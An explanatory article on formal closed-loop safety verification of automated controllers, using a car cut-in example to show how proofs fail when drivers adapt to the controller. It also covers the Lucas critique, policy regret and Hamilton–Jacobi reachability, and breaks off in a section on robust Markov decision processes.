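# Closed-loop verification when others adapt to the verified controller

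## What does closed-loop verification prove?

Closed-loop verification is a family of mathematical methods for proving that a machine under automatic control never gets into a dangerous state. The proof covers a controller together with a model of everything it acts on. The controller is a fixed rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The model includes the machine itself, the road or air it moves through, and the other people and machines there. Researchers apply these methods to cruise control, drones, aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft docking. Many of the controllers they now study are neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can check by reading the code.

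A closed-loop proof covers every case in the model, not just the cases somebody tested, but it holds only if its assumptions are true. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Any proof about the car therefore needs assumptions about the other drivers. Unlike brakes, people can learn how the controller behaves and change what they do, so an assumption about them that was true when the engineers wrote the proof may later become false.

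### Controller, dynamics, loop

The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For two cars in a lane, it can be the gap between them and their two speeds. The controller π takes the state x and returns an action u = π(x), such as a braking command. The dynamics f turn the state and action into the next state, f(x, u). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) substitutes the controller into the dynamics to get a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). This map is the closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. The designers also define a safe set, which contains the states they accept, and a bad set, which contains all the others.

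Much work on neural networks checks the controller alone, which is called open-loop verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical task is to show that a network that reads handwritten digits gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of one image. The network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the developers of the verification tool CORA contrast this with the closed-loop case, where the network might steer a car that has to keep a safe distance over a period of time.

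A network that commands full braking whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 8 metres passes an open-loop check of that property. The check does not show that the car will stop in time, because that depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how the car ahead moves, which the check does not model.

### Three ways to put other agents in the model

The simplest way to model the other agents is with a fixed response rule, a function from situation to behaviour. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) models a platoon of vehicles this way. Each vehicle has its own neural network, which maps the vehicle's state and its neighbours' states to a command. The vehicles respond to one another at every step, but their networks don't change.

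A second way is to use an uncertainty set, the set of behaviours that the proof allows for. Li and colleagues add another input, w, to the dynamics, f(x, π(x), w), and require the property to hold for every w within stated bounds. This gives a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on which w is likely. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) allows noise from unknown distributions and uses only its upper and lower limits. Part of control theory treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses w to cause a crash. A larger set makes the guarantee stronger but harder to prove.

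The third is a probability distribution over what others do. It supports a guarantee that the probability of failure is at most a stated value, provided that others' behaviour follows the distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that road mileage could establish such probabilities. They put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving and asked for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and even then a system that fails once in N hours has a more than 13 percent chance of getting through N hours without a failure. In their view, simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly and still miss a rare, odd manoeuvre by a new policy that confuses human drivers. A distribution of human behaviour measured around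 one controller may therefore not hold around another.

### Following every possible future at once

The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from given starting states under the model. Everett and colleagues define it step by step. R₀ is the set of starting states, R₁ is everything g produces from R₀, R₂ is everything g produces from R₁, and so on. If the model includes an uncertainty set, each step also covers every allowed w. This is called forward reachability, while backward reachability finds the states from which the system can enter a given set. If that set is "collision", the result is the set of states to avoid.

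Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so tools over-approximate them by computing a larger set of simple shape that certainly contains the true one. Suppose a car has just entered the lane 9 to 12 metres ahead of another, both are doing 14 m/s, and the front car may brake at any rate up to 7 m/s². If the rear car stays at 14 m/s, then after 0.6 seconds the front car's speed is between 9.8 and 14 m/s and the gap is between 7.74 and 12 metres. A tool that stores sets as boxes keeps those ranges but loses the relationship between them. Its box includes a 12-metre gap with the front car at 9.8 m/s, which is impossible because braking that hard shortens the gap by 1.26 metres. The next step starts from the whole box, including the impossible combinations.

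The method is still sound. Every box contains every state the model can be in at that step, so if no box overlaps the bad set, this proves that no run of the model enters it. An overlap is inconclusive, because the overlapping part of the box may contain only states the model can't reach. The tool can then cut the box into smaller pieces, which fit more tightly, and try again. Li and colleagues' verifier returns "verified", "falsified" (it has found a concrete counterexample) or "unknown".

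Today's tools can verify some closed-loop systems, but their capabilities are modest. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on twelve closed-loop benchmarks. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, smaller than some networks that tools can check in isolation. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly slows, and the tool must show that the distance stays above a safe minimum for the next five seconds. All four tools proved this, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. But the proof assumes that the car ahead applies a constant braking command of −2 whatever the car behind does, so it doesn't cover harder braking. A spacecraft-docking benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Simulated runs looked fine, but CORA's over-approximation grew too large to be useful. In an aircraft collision-avoidance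 benchmark, one starting condition passed when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations and failed when the pilot chose the worst.

### A car cuts in

We can work through a small case by hand. A car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, when another car cuts in ahead at the same speed. The second car can brake just as hard as the first. If it brakes, the first car takes 0.6 seconds to react, then brakes fully to a stop. How large must the gap be to avoid a collision?

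*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) defines the safe distance as the spacing at which the follower can still avoid a collision if the leading vehicle brakes with its maximum deceleration. Call that deceleration b. A car braking at b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. The follower first covers 0.6v metres at full speed and then needs the same v²/(2b). It stops short of the other car if

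gap + v²/(2b) ≥ 0.6v + v²/(2b).

The braking distances cancel, leaving gap ≥ 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 metres. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) gives the same figure with its cut-in formula, which adds the reaction distance to the car's own braking distance and subtracts the other car's braking distance. If every cut-in leaves at least 9 metres, the car stops with at least 0.6 metres to spare.

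Comparing stopping points doesn't show that the cars stay apart until they stop, or that full braking is the other driver's most dangerous choice. Both can be proved with an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) gives a machine-checked proof for car-following, using the invariant that the follower's position plus its braking distance never exceeds the leader's position plus the leader's braking distance. For the cut-in, the follower's side must also include any reaction distance it still has to cover. The follower's predicted stopping point then stays fixed from the moment the other car brakes. The other car's predicted stopping point stays fixed under full braking and moves forward under anything gentler, so the two points keep their order. The distance between the cars can shrink only while the follower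 is faster, and a faster car with the same brakes needs more road to stop. If the follower's stopping point is behind the other car's, the follower must therefore be behind too.

This covers every pattern of braking for any length of time, whereas a step-by-step computation covers only the seconds it computes. The same arithmetic, run backwards from a collision, marks every gap under 8.4 metres as one that could lead to a crash.

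The proof uses several premises. To see how much each one matters, we can use Strauss and Mitsch's more general safe-distance formula, which they take from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The figures below use b = 7 m/s².

| Premise | Change | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car reacts within 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 11.2 m |
| The car does not speed up while reacting | speeds up at 2 m/s² | 11.3 m |
| The car brakes as hard as the other | own brakes reach only 6 m/s² | 10.7 m |
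| The other car enters at 14 m/s | enters at 12 m/s | 12.1 m |
| Every cut-in leaves at least 9 m | leaves 7 m | still 8.4 m, so 1.4 m short |

The 9-metre guarantee also assumes accurate sensors, full braking force from the first instant, and a leader that stops only by braking, not by hitting something. Any single change in the table invalidates the guarantee.

An engineer can measure some of these on the car. The reaction time looks reasonable. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the automated driving system Autoware.Universe reacted in under 0.7 seconds in all 108 cut-in test runs and was braking from the start in 98 of them. But the 9-metre minimum gap is drawn from traffic records, which describe only what drivers have done so far. A driver could cut in closer, and two of those test runs began with the vehicles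 already overlapping lengthwise.

### Valid proofs, true premises

Suppose a driver cuts in at 7 metres and brakes fully. The car behind hits it at a relative speed of about 4 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply because at least one of its premises is false here. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on what happens on the road.

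One example in the competition involves no other agent. Three tools verified that a controller moves a pendulum into a target range of angles and holds it there, using a model in which the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, and the same controller failed under that model. Both results can be correct for their own models, but someone still has to find out which model resembles the real machine.

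Strauss and Mitsch treat this as a question that a safety proof leaves open, and answer it with a monitor, a program that checks while the car drives whether the latest measurements fit the model. Such a monitor can detect that a premise has failed, but at a 7-metre cut-in it would do so only at the moment of the cut-in, when the car no longer has room to stop.

Everything so far concerns safety, the property of never reaching a bad state. A safety proof does not establish liveness, the property that the system eventually does its job. A car that never leaves the garage meets the 9-metre guarantee. Some specifications cover both safety and liveness. For example, one of the competition's benchmarks requires a robot to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and then be in its goal region. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise wanted driving rules that are useful as well as safe, because an overly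 defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

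## Which responses by others does the analysis already include?

A closed-loop proof includes any reaction by another agent, as long as the rule behind the reaction stays the same. In the cut-in proof, the other driver may brake, ease off and brake again in response to the car behind, and the guarantee still holds. It stops holding once drivers have learned over several weeks that the car always gives way and have started to cut in closer, because they now follow a different response rule from the one in the proof. The proof assumes that people will follow the modeled rule around this particular controller.

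### A rule that stays the same

Let K stand for the controller and, from here on, let g stand for the other driver's response rule rather than for the whole closed loop. The car's action is u = K(x), and the driver's behaviour is w = g(x, u). Substituting both into the dynamics gives the next state:

x′ = f(x, K(x), g(x, K(x))).

With f, K and g fixed, the right-hand side depends only on x, so a tool can compute the reachable set in the usual way.

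This works however complicated g is. The driver may brake because the car braked, and the car may then brake harder in response, and so on for hundreds of steps. The rule may also use memory, in which case the engineer adds the remembered history, such as the last three seconds of traffic, to the state. The engineer also does not need to know g exactly, because a proof over an uncertainty set covers every rule whose outputs stay inside the set.

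### A rule that depends on the controller

Drivers who meet the same controller K day after day get used to it. Their behaviour is then w = g_K(x, u), where g_K is the rule they have come to follow around K. A proof about the loop f(x, K(x), g_K(x, K(x))) therefore applies to K among drivers who are used to it.

Now the company replaces K with another controller, L. Replacing K with L in the equation but keeping g_K gives f(x, L(x), g_K(x, L(x))), which describes L among drivers who still expect K. That may be accurate for the first week, but afterwards the drivers follow g_L, which the old proof does not restrict.

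The same gap arises with a single controller K. Before the launch, drivers follow a rule g₀ that they learned around human drivers, and the engineers' traffic records describe g₀. A proof that uses g₀ covers K's first encounters with these drivers. A year later, the drivers have adapted to K and follow a different rule, g_K. The car's software is the same, so a tool that reruns the old proof will again return "verified", even though the proof still assumes g₀.

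Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, has a notation that separates these cases. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) denote the running policy separately from the policy that shaped the environment, so they can score one policy in an environment shaped by another. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the environment is the same for every policy. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call the change that a new controller causes in other agents' behaviour "endogenous distribution shift".

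In the cut-in example, the relevant part of the driver's rule is to move in if the space is at least a certain length. This threshold is 9 metres around human drivers, and the proof needs it to be at least 8.4 metres. Drivers who learn that the car always yields lower it to 7.5 metres, 0.9 metres less than the proof needs. If one of them then brakes fully, the car behind hits the stopped vehicle at about 3.5 m/s. The figure of 7.5 metres is plausible because *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's robotaxis and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars.

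Within the encounter itself, this driver does nothing that the proof rules out. Only the starting gap is different.

### Reaction, adaptation and a different game

Reaction takes place within an encounter. The behaviour w changes from moment to moment because x and u change, while g stays the same. For example, a driver reacts by pulling away on seeing the car brake.

Adaptation changes g. The same state and the same action by the car now lead to different behaviour because the driver has learned something about the controller. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) distinguish reacting from learning when they discuss earlier robotics research that treats a person and a robot as players in a game. They argue that such models capture the person's reactions, but that a person who only reacts may have learned nothing after many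 rounds. Adaptation usually shows up between encounters, but in their own model a person's understanding of the robot can also change halfway through a task.

A change of the game alters which agents are present, what they can do, or what the rules allow, all of which are fixed in the definition of g. Delivery riders on electric bikes may start using the lane and slip into a 3-metre space. A navigation app may start directing drivers into the robotaxis' lane. A new law may give buses the right to pull out. A model with two cars and a braking command has no symbols for these changes, so no choice of g or g_K can represent them, and the engineer has to write a new model.

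### Making the learner part of the state

An engineer can treat adaptation as reaction by enlarging the state, a technique called state augmentation. Let b be the driver's current belief about the controller, and let the driver's behaviour depend on it: w = g(x, u, b). A learning rule, b′ = ℓ(b, x, u), gives the new belief after each observation. The enlarged state z = (x, b) follows one fixed map, so a tool can compute reachable sets for z just as it did for x. The subscript K disappears because the controller now affects drivers only through what they see it do, and the same learning rule applies to K, L and any other controller.

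Tian and colleagues built a model of this kind for people operating an unfamiliar robot arm. The person's idea of how the arm moves is part of the state, and how that idea improves with practice is part of the dynamics. The robot could then choose movements that taught participants to operate it better.

The simplest learner has two states. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) uses a switching model for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. If the person and the robot head for different bottles, the person adopts the robot's goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own, judging the robot only by its last few steps. In an experiment with 51 people, a robot that planned with this crude model still achieved better results with its human partner than one that strictly followed the person's preference.

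A similar model, with invented numbers, applies to the cut-in. A cautious driver leaves 9 metres and a bold driver leaves 7.5. Each time the car yields, a cautious driver turns bold with probability 0.2. Each time the car closes the space before the driver can enter, a bold driver turns cautious with probability 0.5. Controller K always yields, controller L yields at random in half of all encounters, and every driver starts cautious.

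| Encounter | Bold drivers around K | Bold drivers around L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 36% | 17% |
| 4 | 49% | 21% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 6 | 67% | 25% |
| Long run | 100% | 29% |

Around K, a fifth of the remaining cautious drivers turn bold each time and none turn back. Around L, a cautious driver turns bold with probability 0.1 and a bold one turns back with probability 0.25, so the bold share settles at 0.1/0.35, or 29 percent. Traffic recorded around L would therefore be a poor guide to traffic around K, even though the drivers and their learning rule are the same.

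The percentages affect a probabilistic guarantee but not a worst-case one. A driver may already be bold after one encounter, so from the second encounter on the reachable set contains a collision under either controller. For the probabilistic guarantee, if one driver in a thousand brakes fully after cutting in, the chance of a collision per cut-in around K is zero at the first encounter, 1 in 5,000 at the second and about 1 in 1,500 at the sixth. There would be no collisions in a trial that covered only first encounters.

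An engineer who trusts this model could lower the car's speed to 12.5 m/s wherever people cut in. If the other car enters at that speed too, the required gap is 12.5 × 0.6 = 7.5 metres, and the proof holds for bold drivers. But the slower car has a new controller, and drivers may learn to leave 6 metres in front of it. The two-state learner can't predict that, because it has no state for such a driver.

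### What the engineer has to know about the learner

State augmentation replaces an assumption about how people behave with an assumption about how they learn. The engineer needs to know what drivers believe at the start, what they notice, how they revise their beliefs, and what gap a given belief leads to. Tian and colleagues say that nobody knows the exact form of human learning. People depart from ideal statistical reasoning in many ways, such as overestimating or ignoring part of what they see. Tian and colleagues therefore fitted a learning rule to recordings of people practising, which makes the rule specific to one task. They also had to simplify the physics and the person's goals to make the calculation feasible.

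The safety analysis in *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes in its state a car's belief about whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. It assumes that the person will act only like a type to which the car currently gives at least 20 percent probability. In 1,000 simulated trials where people kept to this assumption, the car never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A controller that guarded against both types throughout also never failed, but took 6.27 seconds. When the simulated people broke this assumption by acting like types with as little as 5 percent probability, the belief-based controller failed in 3.3 percent of trials, while the slower one still never failed.

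An engineer who knew the learning rule could work out how long a guarantee will last. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, applied reachability to a robot's learning algorithm, treating its current estimate as the state. They computed which estimates the robot could reach in a given time, and the shortest and longest time it might need to reach them. For drivers, the same calculation would give the fewest encounters after which they could become bold. But drivers also learn from one another. Someone who has watched a video of a robotaxi giving way may be bold at the first meeting, and a learning rule fitted only to encounters would not account for this.

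### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem decades ago, when governments began to compare policies with statistical models of the economy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote such models as

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policy settings such as tax rates, ε is random disturbance, and θ is a list of numbers that describe how people and firms behave. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and kept θ.

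Lucas objected, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that people act partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's rule for setting policy, the parameters describing people's behaviour are θ(λ), and they change when λ does. His λ corresponds to the controller K, and θ(λ) to the response rule g_K.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. The standard forecast treated any credit as permanent. A firm that expects a permanent credit gains only modestly from buying now, because machines will be just as cheap next year and the credit lowers the resale value of those it owns. If the firm expects the credit to end within a year, it has a strong reason to buy now, because a machine bought at a discount will soon be worth the full price, less wear. Lucas calculated that a credit that came often but never lasted would raise firms'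 desired stock of machines by about seven times as much as the standard forecast predicted. For a credit that was absent for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5, though he thought more realistic delays would lower it somewhat.

Inflation was the example with the highest stakes. The leading models implied that a government could permanently raise output and employment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own goods. Data from a period of steady expectations will show a reliable link between inflation and output, but once a government raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

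Lucas accepted that the econometric models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same argument against traffic simulators.

The critique does not establish how large the shift will be in a particular case. Keynesian economists who tested for such a shift doubted that it explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. Lucas thought economists could estimate θ(λ) from experience if a government follows a stable rule that people understand, but not if it changes policy without a pattern or an announcement. By the same reasoning, a company could hope to measure how drivers adapt to a controller that stays the same for a year, but would have much more trouble with one that changes every two weeks in an unannounced software update.

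### Why recorded reactions cannot score another controller

A company with a year of recordings made under K might try to test L by replaying them with L driving. In the replay, the other cars still do what they did around K, so the test leaves out how they would respond to L. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found the same flaw in a standard measure from the theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that learn while making a series of choices.

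In their setting a player makes a choice X_t in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The opponent can adapt, so the loss f_t(X₁, …, X_t) depends on every choice so far. The usual measure of performance, called regret, compares the player's total loss with that of some fixed choice y:

regret = Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y).

In the last term the opponent is still responding to the player's original choices, while the player secretly makes others. As Arora and colleagues point out, nobody could ever be in that situation. They proposed policy regret, which compares the player with someone who chose y from the start and met the opponent's responses to that:

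policy regret = Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y).

When a player's choices involve chance, both measures use the expected loss. They agree if the opponent ignores the past, but otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, one choice might always provoke the opponent into imposing the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. A player who repeats that choice forever has almost no ordinary regret, because every alternative looks just as bad against an opponent who is already provoked. A controller that made the drivers around it aggressive could look good in a replay for the same reason.

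Arora and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. In their proof, the opponent singles out any choice y that the player makes in the first round with some probability p above zero. The opponent imposes no loss in that round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the player opened with y, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, whereas always making a different choice would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because no choice after the first round affects the loss. A city's drivers would be an opponent of this kind if they decided on the car's first day how to treat it from then on. Later recordings could not show how they would have treated a car that had behaved differently that day.

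The exception is an opponent with a bounded memory, whose response depends only on the player's current choice and the previous m choices. The player can then hold each choice for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. During the first m rounds of a block, the opponent may still be responding to earlier choices, but the remaining rounds show its response to the current one. If drivers remember ten encounters and each block lasts a hundred, at most a tenth of the data reflects earlier choices. Using such blocks, Arora and colleagues turned a standard algorithm for choosing among a fixed number of options into one whose policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The player could instead store the last m choices in the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with m. With two possible choices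 and a memory of 30 rounds, there are about a billion.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the idea to whole controllers in settings where neither side sees the full state, and gives human drivers around a self-driving car as an example. After a controller has run unchanged for m episodes, the opponent's response reaches a fixed rule, g_K, that depends only on that controller. The result gives a condition under which g_K exists and a company can observe it. The learning algorithm keeps one controller for a stretch of episodes and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its current model.

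Bounding the opponent's memory does not by itself make learning practical when there are many controllers to choose from. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that an opponent who remembers only the current controller, and always responds to it in the same way, can still force the learner to try an enormous number of controllers. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible controllers, more than 10³⁰. Learning becomes practical if the opponent responds similarly to similar controllers, and Arora's later result relies on a version of this condition. Without such a condition, a year of experience with K gives no information about L, even if the two differ by one line of code.

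These theorems concern average losses, so they are weaker than a safety guarantee. The learner finds out how others respond to a controller by running it among them, which can cause real collisions.

The memory bound may not hold where people influence one another. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that an early deviation can change what the players observe later, and so alter their play well beyond m rounds, even if each player has a finite memory. For example, two players who each copy the other's last move remember only one round, but a single hostile move will pass back and forth between them indefinitely. Drivers who copy other drivers could likewise keep up a habit long after they have all forgotten the car that started it, in which case a trial that waits only m encounters for old habits to fade would be too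 short.

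## When does a worst-case guarantee hold against someone who knows the controller?

A worst-case guarantee can hold against drivers who adapt, even if nobody knows how they learn. A proof that covers every sequence of behaviours in the uncertainty set also covers any sequence in the set chosen by someone who has read the controller's source code. The guarantee depends on people's behaviour staying inside the set, whatever they have learned.

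### The argument in a few lines

Let W be the uncertainty set and K a fixed controller that makes no random choices. The guarantee is that for every certified starting state x₀ and every sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, … of behaviours in W, the closed loop

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, K(x_t), w_t)

never enters the bad set.

An opponent may choose each w_t by any method, including one that uses K's code, a year of recordings, simulations of what the car will do next, and advice from other drivers. The result is still a list of behaviours w₀, w₁, w₂, …, each in W. The guarantee holds for every such list, so it holds for this one.

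The proof establishes that no sequence in W causes a crash, so even an opponent who knows the controller can't find one there. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know the drivers' adapted rule g_K, as long as its outputs stay in W. A probabilistic guarantee can fail against such an opponent, because someone who knows K can make rare sequences common.

### Five conditions, and how each can fail

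The guarantee holds only if the opponent's behaviour stays in W. Some limits on behaviour are physical and others are habits. In the cut-in example, tyres and road surface limit how hard the front car can brake, whether or not its driver knows the controller. The 9-metre minimum gap is a habit, which drivers can drop. An engineer who expects adaptation should therefore check whether a person could break each bound in W simply by deciding to.

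For the guarantee to hold, the model's state and dynamics have to include everything that can affect the outcome. Someone who studies a controller can look for situations that its model leaves out. For example, two drivers acting together, one in front and one close behind, can trap a car whose model includes only the one in front. The car brakes correctly, and the second driver hits it. If the model assumes accurate measurements, blinding a sensor also voids the guarantee.

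The guarantee holds only while the controller stays as it was when engineers proved it safe. The proof covers every disturbance w but only one controller K, so a software update needs a new proof. A controller that learns while it drives changes without an update, and other people can influence what it learns. For such a controller, engineers have to treat the learned quantities as part of the state and prove safety for every value those quantities can take.

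Every encounter has to begin in a certified state, and the proof has to cover its full duration. The five-second cruise-control proofs don't exclude a crash in the sixth second. An invariant has no time limit, but it still requires a certified starting state. If the certified states include only steady driving, a second cut-in straight after the first may begin while the car is still braking, which the proof doesn't cover. To extend the guarantee to a series of encounters, the engineer has to show that each one ends in a state from which the next can safely begin.

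Finally, the proved property has to be the one people care about. Pedestrians who know that a car always stops for them can hold it at a crossing indefinitely. The safety proof remains valid because all their behaviour is in W. Liveness, which here means that the car eventually gets through, is harder to prove because W also contains a pedestrian who never leaves the road. The engineer has to add a premise, such as that the crossing clears at least once a minute, and people who know the controller can make that premise false.

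### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

So far the controller has been given in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead finds a controller together with the set of states it can keep safe, by treating the problem as a two-player game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One player steers the first aircraft to keep that distance, and the other steers the second aircraft to bring them closer. A state is unsafe if the second player can bring the aircraft within five miles of each other whatever the first player does.

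The state x changes continuously at the rate f(x, u, w). Let d(x) be the distance from x to the bad set, counted as negative inside it, and let the score of a run be the smallest d reached during the run. The controller maximizes the score and the opponent minimizes it. The value function V(x, t) is the score when both play optimally from state x at time t until a final time T. If V(x, t) is positive, the controller can avoid the bad set until T.

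The game also has to specify what each player knows about the other's choices. Bansal and colleagues allow the opponent any non-anticipative strategy, a rule that turns the controller's actions so far into a response. The opponent sees the controller's current action and can respond in the same instant, but can't treat two series of actions differently until they actually differ. With σ for such a strategy, the value is

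V(x, t) = inf_σ sup_u min_{t≤s≤T} d(x(s)),

the lowest score that the opponent's strategies can hold the controller to.

Bansal and colleagues call this the opponent's "instantaneous informational advantage", and they add that the disturbance need not be reacting to anything. Wind doesn't react to an aircraft, for example, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for whatever the pilot does, and imagining an opponent is a way to find it. The same calculation therefore covers the wind and another pilot, whether inattentive or hostile.

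A non-anticipative opponent can't see the future, whereas someone who has read the code can work out what the car will do two seconds from now. This makes no difference once the controller is a fixed function of state and time. In an obstacle-avoidance game, V solves

∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w)} = 0, with V(x, T) = d(x),

where ∇V·f is the rate at which the motion of the state changes V. Let u*(x, t) be the action that attains the maximum. Wherever V is smooth, a run under u* satisfies, for any w,

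dV/dt = ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u*, w) ≥ ∂V/∂t + min_w ∇V·f(x, u*, w) ≥ 0.

V therefore never decreases during the run. The equation also keeps V(x, t) at or below d(x), so a run that starts with V above zero stays out of the bad set until T. This holds for every w, including one chosen with full knowledge of u*.

The guarantee depends on the choice of u*. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) state that a positive value means that for each strategy of the opponent, some series of control actions succeeds. A series that beats one strategy may fail against another, so the engineer needs a rule like u* that works against all strategies. A real controller also acts at intervals and uses a numerical approximation of V, so the program that runs in the car still needs its own proof.

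The standard theorem can class a safe state as unsafe when V is exactly zero. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a state drifts towards a single failure point while both players push it sideways. The controller can push with any force from −1 to 1, but the opponent only with −1 or 1. If the state starts in line with the point, V is zero and the theorem classes the start as unsafe. Yet the controller can wait until the opponent's pushes have moved the state to one side, then push fully in that direction and miss the point. The theorem needs two further conditions, which published versions often omitted. The velocities available to the opponent must form a convex set, meaning that any velocity between two of them is also available, and the set of failures must include its boundary.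 Requiring V to exceed a small positive margin avoids the problem.

Other researchers give the informational advantage to the controller. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, study aircraft that must reach a target window on time without coming into conflict, and let the controller respond instantly to the disturbance. Such a guarantee also assumes that the controller can observe the disturbance without delay. The order of moves does not affect V if f is the sum of one term that depends on u and another that depends on w, because each player's best choice then does not depend on the other's. A model of two cars that each set only their own acceleration has this form.

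The main practical limit is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. Modeling how drivers learn therefore takes much more computation, because their beliefs must be added to the state, while modeling a worst-case opponent requires no extra variables.

### When the controller uses chance

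Order matters a great deal in matching pennies. The controller and an opponent each lay down a coin, and the opponent wins if both show the same side. Suppose the opponent knows the controller's policy.

| Controller's policy | What the opponent sees | Best response | Chance that the opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | The policy | Heads | 100% |
| Heads 70% of the time | The odds | Heads | 70% |
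| Heads 50% of the time | The odds | Either side | 50% |
| Heads 50% of the time | Each result before moving | Copy it | 100% |

A 50/50 policy can be public without losing its value, as long as the individual flips stay secret until the opponent has moved.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the same structure in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects the man to be. In the paper's version, Death knows the man's probability of choosing each city and picks a city with the same probabilities. A man who always stays or always flees is certain to die. Choosing each city half the time gives him an even chance of surviving, and no other policy does as well.

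In most versions of such puzzles, the predictor foresees the action itself, so randomising doesn't help. Bell and colleagues consider it more realistic for AI systems that the predictor knows only the odds, because a program can act pseudo-randomly even when its source code reveals them. The program must keep its seed secret, though. The seed is the starting value from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole series of flips, and anyone who has both the seed and the code can compute them too.

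A proof that the system never reaches a bad state has to hold for every result of every flip. The engineer can therefore let the opponent choose the flips along with w, and the proof then holds even if the opponent sees them in advance. But a proof that failure has at most a 50 percent chance may depend on the opponent not knowing the results. For example, if the controller that yields at random in half of all encounters starts to slow before the other driver has committed, that driver can see the result. If it flips once each morning and keeps to the result all day, the first driver who tests it reveals the result to everyone watching.

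### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward. In the robust version an adversary picks those probabilities from a permitted set. The controller's aim is

sup_K inf_A E[Σ γᵗ r(x_t, u_t)],

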